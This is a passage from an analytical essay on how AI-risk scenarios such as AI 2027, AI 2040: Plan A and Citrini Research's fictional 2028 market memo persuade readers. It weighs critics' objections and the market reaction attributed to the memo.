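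Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, has been the scenario's best-known critic. He called it "scary and vivid" but "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and thought there were almost certainly many years, if not decades, to prepare. His concern about vividness is fair, since experiments show that detail can raise estimates without adding evidence. His objection that the forecast reads like fiction is weaker, because things that sound like fiction sometimes happen. Todd recalls that Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that foresaw the recent progress in mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. That progress is not evidence for this scenario's particular ending, however.

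The authors say in their defence that they aimed for accuracy and never offered the story as a recommendation or an exhortation. They also invited critics to write better scenarios. This answers the charge of propaganda, but not the concern that an entertaining scenario could persuade readers more than its evidence justifies.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, reposted with comments on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the scenario's material about an arms race with China overshadows its case for safety, possibly because Alexander rewrote the text to be more entertaining. The critic guesses that only readers already invested in AI safety would think safety was the most important part.

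Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and appeared to refer to it in an interview when discussing the AI arms race with China. But China may have been his main interest before he read it. Douthat told Kokotajlo that he had spent about two hours thinking "pretty dark thoughts" after reading it. These reactions show that readers can take different things from the same story, but they don't show which reaction was more common.

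Wennerberg, whose November 2026 complaint about flat probabilities and dry qualifiers is discussed above, thinks numbers also fail because people judge whether a speaker means what they say. He argues that somebody who really believed in a 10–50% chance of extinction next year ought to be frantic, so a measured post with charts makes them seem insincere. His evidence is thin. An audience at a book talk laughed when he asked why protesters against data centres and activists against extinction had so little to do with each other, but the book was by a critic of the technology industry. Forecasters are not always calm, either. On the day Wennerberg published his essay, Kokotajlo shared the new forecast on X and said he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to a Chinese-language report by 凤凰网.

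Wennerberg also dislikes the stories. He calls the good and bad scenarios lurid and suspects that their writers take some pleasure in an apocalypse. Whether or not he is right about the writers, his essay raises the possibility, which the controlled experiments did not test, that readers' estimates depend on how frightened the writer seems as well as on what the text contains.

### A recommendation in the form of a story

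The same group published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies make all their research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The group contrasts this plan with four other possible US responses, Plans B, C, D and S. Axios accurately described the scenario as a call to slow down, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that it was worth recommending a good plan even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

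Readers who learned from the press to treat the title *AI 2027* as a predicted date will misread *AI 2040* as a forecast of superintelligence in 2040. Its authors think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and the title gives the date they would like to delay it until.

The text also mixes recommendation with prediction. The AI Futures Project says that it recommends adopting the plan and predicts the effects that follow in the story. Readers should therefore judge most of the story on the assumption that the plan is adopted. Suppose a reader thinks the two governments have a 5% chance of signing the deal, and that the deal would have a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The story of a deal that works then has a probability of 3%. The reader can use the 3% to judge whether the story will happen, but somebody deciding whether to support the plan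 should compare the 60% with the chance of avoiding a catastrophe without a deal.

The authors' case for detail has changed along with their purpose. They now emphasise *scenario scrutiny*, which means trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which a policy succeeds. Writers who try this often find that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or has worse side effects. In *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, Larsen (2026) argues that rival proposals stay abstract, which makes their contradictions harder to spot, and calls for a large set of competing stories.

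This claim is about how writing a scenario affects the writer, and it can be true even if reading the finished story makes people overconfident. A written scenario may also help a careful reader find what is missing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post praised it for laying out the chain of events, then pointed out that it assumed political leaders would see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028. The commenter also noticed that none of the scenarios had the US government take over the AI companies. A list of five plans can leave out a possible route, as a fault tree can.

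Wennerberg points out that Plan A ends with friends drinking champagne at an End of the World Party, while Plan S, in which people stop building such AI, gets a few short paragraphs. The authors consider Plan S unrealistic, but readers who find it harder to picture may judge it less realistic partly for that reason.

### A memo dated June 2028

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February 2026, with the subtitle "Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future" (Greenberg, *How Dangerous Is This Market?*). It is written as a market memo from June 2028, looking back. In the memo, AI has displaced so many white-collar workers that unemployment stands at 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fortune*).

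The memo treats the crash as having already happened and explains how it came about, much as a premortem does. *AI 2027* instead moves forward in time and lets the reader discover the ending.

OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the memo's opening, which calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and offers it as preparation for "left tail risks", meaning severe but improbable losses. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points on the Monday. IBM fell 13%, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, which the memo had named, each lost more than 9%. Software shares as a whole dropped 3.82%.

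It is unclear how much of this the memo caused. Fortune (2026) attributed the panic both to the memo's fictional scenario and to a real event, the Supreme Court ruling that President Trump's tariffs were illegal, which was followed by contradictory announcements about new ones. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* adds that investors were already uneasy about a tool Anthropic had released that month. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that self-published fiction might, for the first time, have helped push the market down. A better test would compare the companies the memo named with similar ones it did not, over the same hours.

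In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which sounded like live news. In both cases, he wrote, the audience had been told the story was fiction and some people reacted anyway.

Investors could have sold shares without mistaking fiction for news. An investor who expects a 38% fall if the memo's future comes true, and no change otherwise, should accept a price 1% lower if the memo raises their estimate of the chance of that future by 2.6 percentage points (0.38 × 2.6 ≈ 1). Someone who had never thought about AI in this way might reasonably make that revision. Others may have kept their own estimate and sold because they expected everybody else to sell. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of the memo within days.
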